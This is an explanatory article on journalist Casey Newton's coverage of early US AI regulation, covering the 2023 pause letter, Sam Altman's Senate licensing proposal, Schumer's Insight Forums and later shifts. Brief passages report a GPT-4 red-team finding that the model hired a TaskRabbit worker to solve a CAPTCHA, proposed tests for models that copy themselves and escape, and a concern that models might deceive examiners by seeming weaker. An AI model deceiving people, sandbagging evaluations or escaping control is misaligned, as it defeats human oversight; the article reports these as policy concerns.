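# Casey Newton on Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and the first congressional efforts on AI

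## Casey Newton's views on AI and regulation by May 2023

In 2023 the United States government made its first broad attempts to govern artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate hearing in May that developers of the most powerful AI models should need a license. In the autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine closed meetings on AI, and at the end of October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on it. The companies building the technology were among those asking for rules. Some observers took their requests as sincere, while others suspected them of wanting rules that would shut out their competitors.

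Casey Newton, a technology journalist in San Francisco, wrote about much of this as it happened. He edits Platformer, a newsletter on technology and democracy that he founded in October 2020 after years as Silicon Valley editor of the technology site The Verge. He had mainly covered how social media companies decide what people may post and how they treat the workers who enforce those decisions. According to *Casey Newton*, the biography on his website, he was a National Magazine Award finalist for reporting on how building the internet had harmed the people who did the work.

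In *About Platformer*, Newton traces his criticism of social media companies to 2017, when it came out that foreign actors had manipulated Facebook and Twitter. Until then, he had covered the companies mainly as businesses and held what he calls a "blinkered" assumption that social networks were harmless fun. That October, he began a daily newsletter and started to treat the companies as "quasi-states" whose decisions greatly affect the lives of people who never chose them.

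Newton came to cover AI partly by accident. He and Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, pitched the weekly podcast Hard Fork to the Times in 2021, expecting to cover cryptocurrency. By the time the show started in the fall of 2022, the crypto boom was fading, and a few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newton (2026) recalls in *What was Hard Fork?* that the hosts soon had executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the show regularly and questioned them about safety from the beginning. This gave him regular access to the people whose motives were in dispute. Hard Fork ended in September 2026, and NPR (2026) announced the pair's new show, Machine Gods, the same month.

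In January 2025 Newton's partner, now his fiancé, started work as a software engineer at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Newton describes the relationship in Platformer's *Ethics policy* and discloses it above AI columns such as Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* (June 2025) and *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). He wrote everything he published in 2023 at least a year before his partner started the job.

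### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are bent to serve the industry they are meant to control. Suppose a city requires taxi drivers to hold permits to keep unsafe cars off the road, and fills the permit board with owners of existing cab companies. The board then stops issuing permits. The owners face no new competitors, and passengers wait longer and pay more, but the rule still looks like a safety measure.

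A company can have other reasons to ask for regulation, and an outsider will struggle to tell them apart. A large firm can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. But a firm may also want one national rule instead of many local ones, or hope that government approval will make customers trust its product. It may even believe the product is dangerous but refuse to slow down alone because its rivals would take its customers, a problem that only a rule binding all of them would solve.

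In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes the usual accusation against AI companies, which is that they call their product unsafe so that the government will trust a few large, well-connected firms with it and ban everybody else. He thinks the accusation is plainly false, because the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and researchers with no stake in the firms share the worry. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. This is decent evidence that the executives believe what they say about danger. It is weaker evidence about whether a given rule they propose would also protect them, since a person can be sincere about a risk and still favor the remedy that burdens him least.

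### The case for a pause

On March 29, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause development of their next generation of models for six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The companies said little in reply, but many others commented, and Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, found much of the commentary critical.

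Newton agreed with the letter the next day in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. He wrote that as recently as November he might have shrugged at the state of AI, because he had watched big companies oversell it for years, but four months of releases had changed his mind. He had mistaken a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat for a real one. One of Meta's language models had leaked onto the forum 4chan, and someone soon had it running on a laptop. OpenAI was letting its newest model, GPT-4, use the internet through plug-ins, which raised fears of new kinds of harm. Newton asked the company about this and got no answer. Technology companies were also cutting staff from their AI ethics teams.

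Newton discussed the letter's critics at length. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had called it a "hot mess" and argued that talk of doom helps AI companies by making them look more powerful than they are. Several people on the original list of signatories had never signed. Forbes had reported that most of the institute's money came from Musk, who had AI ambitions of his own, and Newton said that he steeply discounted anything Musk said. The columnist Ezra Klein had raised a different objection the month before, arguing that the business model mattered more than the pace, because an AI system funded by advertising might become very good at manipulating people, however slowly it arrived.

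Newton called these "good and necessary criticisms" and did not try to refute them. He still found the case for a pause persuasive because AI seemed to be changing faster than society could take in, with possible effects on jobs, the information people rely on, cybersecurity and relations between states. By comparison, a short halt to models larger than those already released felt to him like "a minor request." His argument is weakest in assuming that the halt would have few drawbacks. He did not discuss who would enforce it or what a laboratory that ignored it might gain in the meantime, and an opponent of the pause would press hardest on those points.

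Newton thought a pause was useful only as time to work out rules, and he reported one concrete proposal. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher whose work he had covered before, had served on OpenAI's "red team" for GPT-4, which played the part of attackers to find out what the model would do wrong. The team discovered, for instance, that the model would hire an unsuspecting TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI fixed that before release. Ovadya objected that such tests examine the model but not the society about to receive it. He proposed "violet teaming," which meant bringing in people from schools, journalism, the military and other fields before a release, so that they could prepare their institutions and perhaps use the model itself to build defenses.

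Newton liked the idea and said that companies might adopt it voluntarily or "at the insistence of a new federal agency." But he thought it was at best part of the regulation needed. He also asked, without answering, whether anyone should be able to run a model as big as GPT-4 on a laptop and how much of the internet such models should reach. He left open, too, whether an existing agency could regulate them or a new one was needed, and how quickly Congress could create one.

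By the end of March, Newton supported some kind of regulation but had no settled view on who should carry it out. He also had little confidence in the people who would have to decide. "It will take time for our sclerotic government to come up with answers," he wrote. Slow government is a reason to hold the technology back until government catches up, but it also makes it less likely that a six-month slowdown would be enough. Newton made the first point but did not address the second, beyond granting that a slowdown was not a complete answer. Soon afterward, Platformer ran *The regulators come for OpenAI*, a column on officials' questions about matters from data privacy to defamation.

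### "Why I'm having trouble covering AI"

In the second week of May, just before Google's annual developer conference, Newton published *Why I'm having trouble covering AI* in Platformer. He expected the conference to give him a long list of new AI features to write about, but he was uneasy about covering them in the usual way because the people who had thought hardest about the technology could not agree on whether it was a convenience or a catastrophe.

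Newton used two AI researchers to show the range of views on the technology's risks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that current AI depends on, had left Google the week before, partly to speak freely about the risks. He feared a flood of misinformation, large job losses and killer robots, and said that part of him regretted his life's work. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another early figure in the field, thought such fears were misplaced. He argued that good actors would use AI to counter bad ones, and that machines that surpassed human intelligence would take no interest in humans.

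Newton reasoned that a reporter who believes Hinton should put the danger at the center of every story, even one about a minor product, while one who believes Schmidhuber can write about features and how people use them. He did not choose between them but leaned toward Hinton. He noted that more AI researchers sided with Hinton, and he had recently spent time with safety researchers who wanted to halt AI development for a long time and spend far more on safety work. He found their claim that the average person had not grappled enough with the risks convincing. He also acknowledged a pull the other way, having gone into technology writing because he loved new gadgets. He wondered how he would feel about his 2022 piece on how the image generator DALL-E could power "a creative revolution" if things turned out badly.

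The column's hardest question came from another writer, Max Read. If doom is a serious possibility, journalists should arguably mention it all the time, but do the warnings then serve as advertising for the companies? Bender had said much the same in March. The worry is similar to the suspicion of regulatory capture, except that it concerns attracting customers and investors rather than persuading lawmakers to adopt a rule. A warning could have both effects, or neither, and still be true. Newton wrote that he had reached no solid conclusion.

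Newton did make one commitment on AI, in a paragraph he added to the statement of beliefs on Platformer's About page, which every new subscriber receives by email. He predicted advances in productivity and creativity, and warned of "serious and potentially existential risks to life as we know it." He said his coverage rested on the belief that "fears of massive disruption may be justified, and require urgent attention." The word "may" let him treat the danger as urgent without predicting that it would arrive. The paragraph did not cover what kind of law he wanted. He also told readers he would keep writing about new products, with a baseline of skepticism.

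### What he took from social media

Much of this reasoning came from his years of covering Facebook and Twitter. In his March Platformer column, he wrote that lies on social networks had spread faster than anyone could moderate them, and hate speech had inspired violence before tempers could cool. Networks that slowed viral posts or added context to them had become harder to abuse. He thought AI would likewise do more damage if the industry kept going at full speed. The comparison is loose, because slowing a viral post addresses a harm that moderators have already learned to recognize, while a pause in building models comes before anyone knows quite what to guard against.

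In a May Platformer piece, Newton wrote about how late reporters had been to scrutinize technology companies. After the 2016 presidential election, critics told technology reporters that they had spent too long hyping the companies and too little time on how such rapid growth might affect everyone else. Newton accepted most of this criticism. He thought it truer to say that reporters had "criticized the wrong things than nothing at all," but he conceded that he and many colleagues would cover the years from 2010 to 2016 differently if they could do it again. The serious scrutiny began in 2017, after social networks had already had whatever effect they would have on the election.

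With AI there was a chance to begin earlier, and the new lines on the About page were a small step toward that. But Newton saw that it would be harder than in 2017, when reporters and politicians were looking back at things that had already happened. The question about AI was what it was about to do to people, which he called "speculative." Anyone who takes that lesson seriously will want rules before there is proof of harm, and will have to rely on forecasts, many of them from the companies the rules would govern.

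### The readers' seven principles

Newton had ended by asking readers for better ideas, and dozens wrote in. He sorted their answers into seven principles and published them in Platformer as *How you want me to cover artificial intelligence* on May 16, 2023, the day of Altman's testimony. The column mentions the hearing in its opening and again in its list of links, through a Wall Street Journal report. The previous week's piece had not mentioned the hearing, and its only link about Altman concerned his low opinion of remote work.

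Readers told Newton to define his terms, explain more and predict less, and avoid hype. They wanted stories about the people who build AI systems and the people those systems affect. They also wanted him to judge individual products as business strategy, explain the tradeoffs in any policy, and remember that nothing about AI is inevitable.

Several of the readers' suggestions bear directly on regulation. One commenter, Matthew Varley, pointed out that the same technology removes background noise from video calls and produces deepfake voices. A law aimed at "AI" in general would cover both, and Newton promised to say "large language model" when he meant one. Another commenter, Rachel Parker, wanted the possibility that four or five companies might control the future of AI discussed "thoroughly and without mercy." The same concern about concentrated power lies behind the charge of regulatory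 capture. Readers also urged Newton to resist any claim that it was already too late to regulate the technology meaningfully.

The advice on prediction was harder to reconcile with what he had written the week before. Readers were tired of speculation about the distant future, especially where it crowded out present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Sahil Shah thought that writers who stuck to immediate uses would have more influence than those who dwelt on existential threats. "Point taken," Newton replied, and he promised fewer anxious predictions. Yet he kept the existential risks in view, opening the same column with the remark that many executives and researchers wanted an industrywide slowdown and deeply believed the danger justified one. He then described Washington as "typically late to any party" on technology regulation, but saw "some hopeful signs" in that day's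 hearing that this time would be different.

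## Altman's call for licensing in May 2023, and what he asked for later

The hearing that raised Newton's hopes took place before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and that it had to act on AI before the risks became real.

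Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a prominent critic of the technology. Hendrix (2023) published a record of the session, *Transcript*, the same day.

In his opening statement, Altman offered licensing as something the government "might consider." He was firmer when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, could take licenses away, and made sure developers met safety standards. He would build those standards around tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One test would check whether a model could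 copy itself and escape from the computers it ran on. He would also require independent audits, so that experts outside the company and the agency also judged whether a model met the standards.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already argued for licensing by comparing AI to nuclear power. Nobody can build a reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Graham wanted an agency that could likewise put an AI company out of business by withdrawing its license. Altman agreed. He also thought American rules would need some international counterpart, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He argued that the United States could press other countries to join because of its power over the supply of advanced chips and over the companies that make the models.

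### Whom a license would have covered

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any such law would have to define what it regulated, and asked Altman to try. Altman said the easiest definition would be a compute threshold, covering only models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. He said the number would have to change as researchers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that could manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, or one that could help create new biological agents.

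The choice between computing power and capability as the test for a license matters more than it seemed in the exchange, because a developer can estimate the computing power a model will need before training begins, but nobody can test what the model does until at least part of the training is done. Altman had spoken of licensing both the development and the release of models. A capability test works well enough as a condition of release, but the agency would need another measure for permission to start training, and computing power is the obvious one.

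Altman wanted the strictest rules for OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Start-ups, independent researchers and developers of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download and run, would face lighter rules as long as their models stayed below the threshold. He still wanted some rules for them, because a smaller model could also do great harm. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the most advanced models, Altman saw both a danger and an advantage, since the government would have fewer developers to watch.

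The license was also meant mainly for models that did not yet exist. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, brought up a fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested. Altman said a rule requiring labels on generated images would deal with that, and she replied that such a rule did not require a licensing scheme. He agreed and explained that the scheme was for later systems, as the industry approached artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

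That answer fits poorly with one of the thresholds he gave Ossoff, because if the ability to persuade was enough to require a license, GPT-4 might have needed one already. Earlier in the hearing, Altman told Hawley that language models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. Marcus cited early research in which models with built-in opinions shifted their users' views.

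### Rules for uses or rules for models

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying technology alone. IBM called this "precision regulation." The law would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and for riskier uses they would have to assess the likely effects, including bias. A bank that used AI to decide who got a loan would face far heavier duties than a shop that used the same model to write advertisements.

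Graham asked her whether the country needed a new agency, and she said she did not think so. She argued that existing regulators could act in their own fields immediately, and that Congress should not delay this while it designed a new agency. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she answered "absolutely," but then spoke only of giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses.

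Hirono found a harder problem with the approach that IBM's Montgomery proposed. A person can ask the same model for a joke or for material to commit election fraud, so a regulator cannot neatly sort general-purpose models by use. The approach works best when a business adopts AI for a known task and someone is answerable for the result, and less well when millions of people use one chatbot for purposes its maker never listed.

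Marcus agreed with Altman that an agency was needed and wanted it to have cabinet rank. His model was the Food and Drug Administration. A company that planned to offer an AI system to 100 million people would first have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweighed the harms, which outside scientists would check. The agency would keep watching after release and could recall a product. This would have reached further than Altman's plan in one respect, because a fairly ordinary chatbot could come under review if it had enough users.

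The two men also differed over the six-month pause that Newton had supported in March. Marcus had signed the open letter calling for it, but he told Hawley that he cared most about holding back large-scale releases until developers had good safety cases. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly (the transcript prints his reply under Hawley's name). He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that a pause of fixed length would leave everyone wondering what to do when it ended. He preferred standards that a model had to meet before training could continue.

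Hawley doubted that an agency would help, because he thought industries usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them. Marcus had raised the same danger, regulatory capture, a little earlier. Hawley proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Marcus did not want to rule lawsuits out but thought they would be too slow, since a case can take a decade.

### A friendly reception

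Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them." Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new regulator. "I love my current job," Altman answered, and offered to recommend other people. He also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough to cover his health insurance. Even Marcus, who had criticized OpenAI in his opening statement, said Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him.

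Some of this goodwill predated the hearing. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately, and Booker mentioned earlier conversations with Altman. In WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, Will Oremus of The Washington Post described a mood very different from that of hearings where lawmakers berate social media executives.

Blumenthal explained the warmth in his closing remarks. He said many industries tell Congress "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules," and then turn out to dislike every rule, but he sensed that these witnesses were different. He was less sure about the agency. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, and he warned that the companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

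### Whether the plan could have become law

The journalist Timothy B. Lee raised the most detailed objections that week in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. He thought licensing would greatly expand federal power over AI and that its supporters had barely explained how it would work. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told him she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal because it did not match existing law.

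Lee doubted that anyone could write the tests. Republicans and Democrats would disagree about what counted as disinformation, and Kaminski expected the courts to strike down any requirement for a license to produce political speech with AI. A model capable enough to be dangerous might also deceive its examiners by appearing weaker and less dangerous than it was. A model that was safe alone could become part of a dangerous system. Programmers were already connecting language models to software such as Auto-GPT, which let the models make and carry out plans, though not yet very well.

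Altman's testimony partly addresses the first of these problems. The standards he proposed covered capabilities such as self-copying and help with biological agents, which a regulator could test for without deciding which political claims were true. That defense is weaker if persuasion counts as a dangerous capability, as he told Ossoff it should. He proposed outside audits, but a model that can deceive an agency may deceive an auditor too. He also told Ossoff that the law should limit both what a released model could do and what it did, which partly addresses the problem of models built into larger systems. He did not explain who would monitor those systems or how.

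Altman left out much else, including a number for the compute threshold and how long a review would take, and he promised to send Kennedy and Ossoff further details. This is a reasonable way to answer a senator with seven minutes for questions, and Congress has staff to turn an outline into a bill. But Lee's complaint holds for the proposal as it stood that day, which sketched a regulator without settling the hardest part, what a developer must show about a model for it to pass.

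Lee wanted Congress to wait a year or two before passing a major bill. In the meantime it could pay for research on AI's harms and set up an agency to look for weaknesses in the cybersecurity of power plants, pipelines and other systems, which would also help against human attackers. He worried that an early licensing law would protect OpenAI and Google from start-ups. He also questioned the lesson that the senators, like Newton, had drawn from social media. He was not sure Congress could have foreseen the damage 10 or 20 years earlier, and there was still no agreement on how to repair it. But waiting also carried a risk, because if the dangerous models had arrived in that time, the government would have had to build its regulator in a hurry.

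### How Newton covered the hearing

Newton gave the testimony only a few sentences in Platformer that day. He relied on a New York Times report by Cecilia Kang for the details of the licensing plan. He added that Altman had received "a fairly friendly reception" and that lawmakers would clearly pay closer attention to what the industry did next. He did not say whether he thought a licensing agency was a good idea.

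Three days later, on May 19, Hard Fork released an episode with Kang as a guest, which The New York Times listed as *Mr. Altman Goes to Washington + Casey Goes on This American Life* (2023). According to the episode description, Altman and the lawmakers seemed to agree that it was time to regulate AI. The description also questions whether this would actually happen, since so many other proposals to regulate technology had come to nothing. Kang was there to explain whether Congress would act and what a law might look like. The rest of the episode was Newton's interview with Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety. The description contains no opinion from Newton on licensing, and its question about Congress cannot be attributed to him.

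### What Altman asked for in 2025

Altman did not testify to Congress again until May 8, 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Donald Trump was president by then and had made it a priority to remove what he saw as barriers to AI. The Senate Commerce Committee called its hearing "Winning the AI Race," and its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by attacking European-style regulation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, recorded the session and noted the change in Altman's stance.

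Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman said it would be "disastrous." The question was easy to agree with, since few witnesses would defend anything "heavy-handed." Still, the license he had proposed two years earlier was a form of prior approval, because it would have required a model to pass the government's tests before release. He justified his answer by citing access to training data, chips and data centers, and the need to make products the world wanted to use, but he did not explain what was now wrong with the safety tests.

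Altman was more cautious than the other witnesses even about voluntary measures. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set standards for AI. Executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center operator CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He was content for a government body to adopt standards once the industry had worked them out.

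Altman kept some of his 2023 position. He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that it made sense to regulate according to risk, and he told John Hickenlooper of Colorado that outside testing was an important part of OpenAI's process, though Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary evaluations. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the companies could regulate themselves, Altman said no. He said "I think some policy is good," but that he had grown more afraid it could go too far.

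In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of turning to jingoism and "opposing all meaningful regulation." Altman's reply to Schatz makes "all" hard to prove, but he named no binding rule on dangerous models that he would support. He had already raised competition with China in 2023, when Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman's first answer was that it might slow American companies and let China get ahead. By 2025 that risk had become central to his argument.

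Senators' positions had changed too. In 2023 Graham, a Republican, had pressed the witnesses to support licensing. At the later hearing Schatz, a Democrat, said he knew of nobody, even in his own party, who was proposing European-style approval in advance. Altman asked the first committee for a licensing agency and warned the second against anything like one. Both treated him warmly, so their warmth is poor evidence of how much support his original proposal had.

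Newton and Roose interviewed Altman in June 2025 before an audience of nearly 700 in San Francisco. Newton reported in Platformer that Roose asked why Altman seemed less enthusiastic about regulation than before. Altman replied that "jaded" was not quite the word, but it was close to how he had come to feel about policymakers' ability to cope with the speed of the technology. Newton summarized this as a belief that AI was evolving too fast for policymakers to regulate effectively.

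The full answer, which Hard Fork broadcast that week, was less absolute. Altman still thought some regulation was necessary, and he could not imagine a society deciding it needed no framework for very powerful systems. He wanted rules that covered the riskiest capabilities and could adapt as the technology changed. He feared that a detailed law would take three years to write and be out of date when it was finished, and he thought different rules in each state would make it very difficult to offer services. Earlier that year he had supported letting federal law override state AI rules, and the Republican budget bill then before Congress contained a version of that idea.

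In 2023 the speed of AI was an argument for the agency. Graham wanted a regulator because it could be more nimble than Congress, and Altman said he would be enthusiastic about one. In 2025 Altman described adaptable rules for risky capabilities. These sound much like the work he had once meant that agency to do, but he no longer said who should do it.

Newton's sharpest comment on Altman in that column was more about his conduct on stage than his policy. Altman had walked onstage before he was introduced and challenged the hosts about The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. He later apologized. Newton wrote that Altman once had to answer to a nonprofit board with varied views on building AI safely, but that it now felt as though "the only rules he is playing by these days are his own."

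## Schumer's AI Insight Forums and the early federal bills

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency, Schumer announced another way for senators to learn about AI. He argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). At a hearing, the members of one committee question a few witnesses, and most other senators never hear the answers. Schumer wanted the whole Senate to hear from the same experts within a few months, after which the committees would write the bills.

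Lawmakers had a lot to learn. Hard Fork had featured Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman and AI enthusiast, in March. The episode description, reproduced on Chartable, included a question about what it meant that most of Congress seemed not to understand the technology.

Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023, with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The senators invited a different group to each forum and kept out the press and the public. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests in all. The first forum was general, and each later one had a theme, such as innovation, jobs, elections, copyright, "doomsday scenarios" or national security.

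Guests could speak more freely than witnesses at a hearing, but they had little time. At the fourth forum, 16 people had two hours to cover AI in finance, health care, housing and hiring. Several of them told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of that time. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and racial equity, wanted to say more about bias in bank lending but never got another turn.

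### Who was in the room

The first forum had 22 guests and drew more than 60 senators, who were not allowed to ask questions. Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023) lists Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM among those present. Bill Gates and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also attended. The guests from outside the industry included Maya Wiley, who leads a coalition of civil rights groups, and Meredith Stiehm, president of the Writers Guild of America West.

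Critics objected to the guest list before the forum began. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, wrote that this was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities." Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, added that many of these executives had publicly welcomed regulation while their lobbyists fought it in private. Triveni Gandhi of the software company Dataiku told her that Congress had often written rules that favored established firms. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law, and Josh Hawley also criticized the format.

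Schumer defended the guest list in his opening speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. He called the guests "a very balanced group", although about 60 percent of them came from prominent technology companies, and said he had invited skeptics from labor and civil rights organizations as well as from inside the industry. Some later forums were more balanced. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth, welcomed its wider range of voices but regretted that the most visible forum had lacked it. But the last forum, on national security, consisted mostly of technology and defense companies, with only two civil liberties groups and one union.

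Holding the forums in private is harder to defend than the choice of guests. Executives might speak more candidly in private, but voters could not compare what the executives told senators with what their lobbyists asked for afterward.

### What the guests agreed on

According to a transcript published by Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer said outside the first forum that he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI and that every guest had raised a hand. He took this as a message that Congress had to act. But his question did not distinguish guests who wanted voluntary standards from those who wanted licenses. Some guests called for a new agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed a new AI agency, according to an NPR report carried by KUNC (2023), so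 a licensing bill would have struggled in the House even if the Senate had passed one.

At the second forum, in October, Evan Smith, the head of the software company Altana, described a federal agency to "regulate and license all things AI" as among the most extreme positions he had heard. He told VentureBeat that he did not want five or six companies to control the technology. Altman proposed a narrower license, but Smith's worry about concentration applies to it too.

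At the eighth forum, Schumer began by asking each of the 17 guests for their "p(doom)," the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe. The group then discussed regulatory capture, and whether alarm about AI came from real fear or from a wish to keep out competitors. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the second explanation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the March letter calling for a pause, noticed that the guests who put the probability at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

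Russell's observation counts against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which people with money in AI exaggerate its dangers, but it does not settle the matter. The guests included senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds start-ups. A rule that protected the large laboratories could hurt a start-up investor. A meeting that two of the companies under suspicion attended was also a poor place to judge their motives.

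### What the early bills would have done

Only one of the prominent proposals that autumn took up Altman's licensing idea. In September, Richard Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a one-page framework that would require companies to register with a new agency before developing "sophisticated general-purpose AI models" such as GPT-4, and to register models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It covered both the powerful models Altman wanted regulated and the risky uses IBM's witness had emphasized. The framework was a change for Hawley, who had doubted in May that an agency would help.

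The two senators had not yet written the bill, and Timothy B. Lee's *Regulating AI won't be easy*, published in Understanding AI, explained why that would be difficult. If the law covered any model more powerful than GPT-4, it would apply to small open-source projects as computing became cheaper. They would lack the money to comply, and some would move abroad. If the agency instead raised the threshold as the best models improved, it could concentrate on the leading companies, but models as capable as those it had once licensed would reach everyone a couple of years later. Lee still preferred to protect likely targets, and now also suggested stricter rules for biology laboratories. Licensing is compatible with that approach, since a two-year delay would give the laboratories and power plants time to prepare.

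Other senators worked on narrower problems. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, promoted the AI Labeling Act, which would have required companies to clearly label AI-generated content. Schatz said this put the burden on companies instead of leaving consumers to work out what was real. In October, Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn and two colleagues released a draft of the NO FAKES Act, which dealt with unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness in recordings and films. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the draft, but the Motion Picture Association wanted stronger protection for free speech first.

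The four hosts of the forums introduced the most modest of these measures, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. It would have set up a program to reward people who found flaws in AI systems and required reports on data sharing, the regulation of AI in finance and military uses of AI, but it would not have required anything like a license.

### The roadmap of May 2024

When the forums ended, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. Schumer called drafting broad bipartisan legislation "exceedingly ambitious." The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for AI policy, with sections that matched the forums. They proposed spending $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research and development. On many other subjects, they encouraged committees to consider whether new laws were needed.

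Emily Bender, who had criticized the pause letter, and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the document in a podcast episode titled *Senate Dot Roadmap Dot Final Dot No Really Dot Docx* (Bender and Hanna, 2024). "The most concrete thing that comes out of this is a number," Hanna said of the document's first section, referring to the $32 billion. The senators attributed the figure to a national security commission, but Schumer had also heard it from a guest at the first forum. The hosts liked some parts of the document, such as more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test AI systems.

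Thirteen organizations, including the research group AI Now and the civil rights group Color of Change, wanted laws rather than another plan for making them, and responded with a shadow report called *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. According to Bender's summary, the senators had ignored a decade of research on the harms AI was already causing and had spent a year on meetings while the companies carried on.

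The senators could reply that Schumer had always meant the committees to draft the bills, so a roadmap without legal text was what he had promised. Later events have better supported the complaint about lost time. Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Schumer lost control of its agenda before Congress had passed any comprehensive AI law. In December 2025, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI legislation listed only one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act (Steptoe, 2025). Trump signed the act in May 2025, and it covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes.

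### Newton and the forums

Newton appears to have written no column about the forums. On September 12, the day before the first one, he published *Nine wild details from the new Elon Musk biography* in Platformer. Musk attended the forum the next morning. Newton's links on September 12 included the companies' voluntary safety pledge to the White House but not Schumer's meeting. Hard Fork covered Musk's biographer and the antitrust case against Google that week.

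Judging by their headlines, none of the columns that Platformer ran from late September 2023 to January 2024 was about the forums. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of Hard Fork* shows that the hosts discussed lawsuits against Meta three days after the second forum, and Biden's executive order two days after the third and fourth. In May 2024, Newton wrote about Google's and OpenAI's products in *Google's AI search setback* and other columns, and he seems not to have written about the roadmap. There is therefore no verdict of his on Schumer's method to report.

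### The fight over state laws

Newton paid closer attention to Congress in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill, which could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. In June he published *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* in Platformer. Its subtitle said that "even the right is starting to get nervous about what might go wrong" and described the measure as a ban on "any AI regulation at all." That description was too broad, because Congress could still have passed AI laws. But it had passed almost none, so for most purposes only the states were regulating AI.

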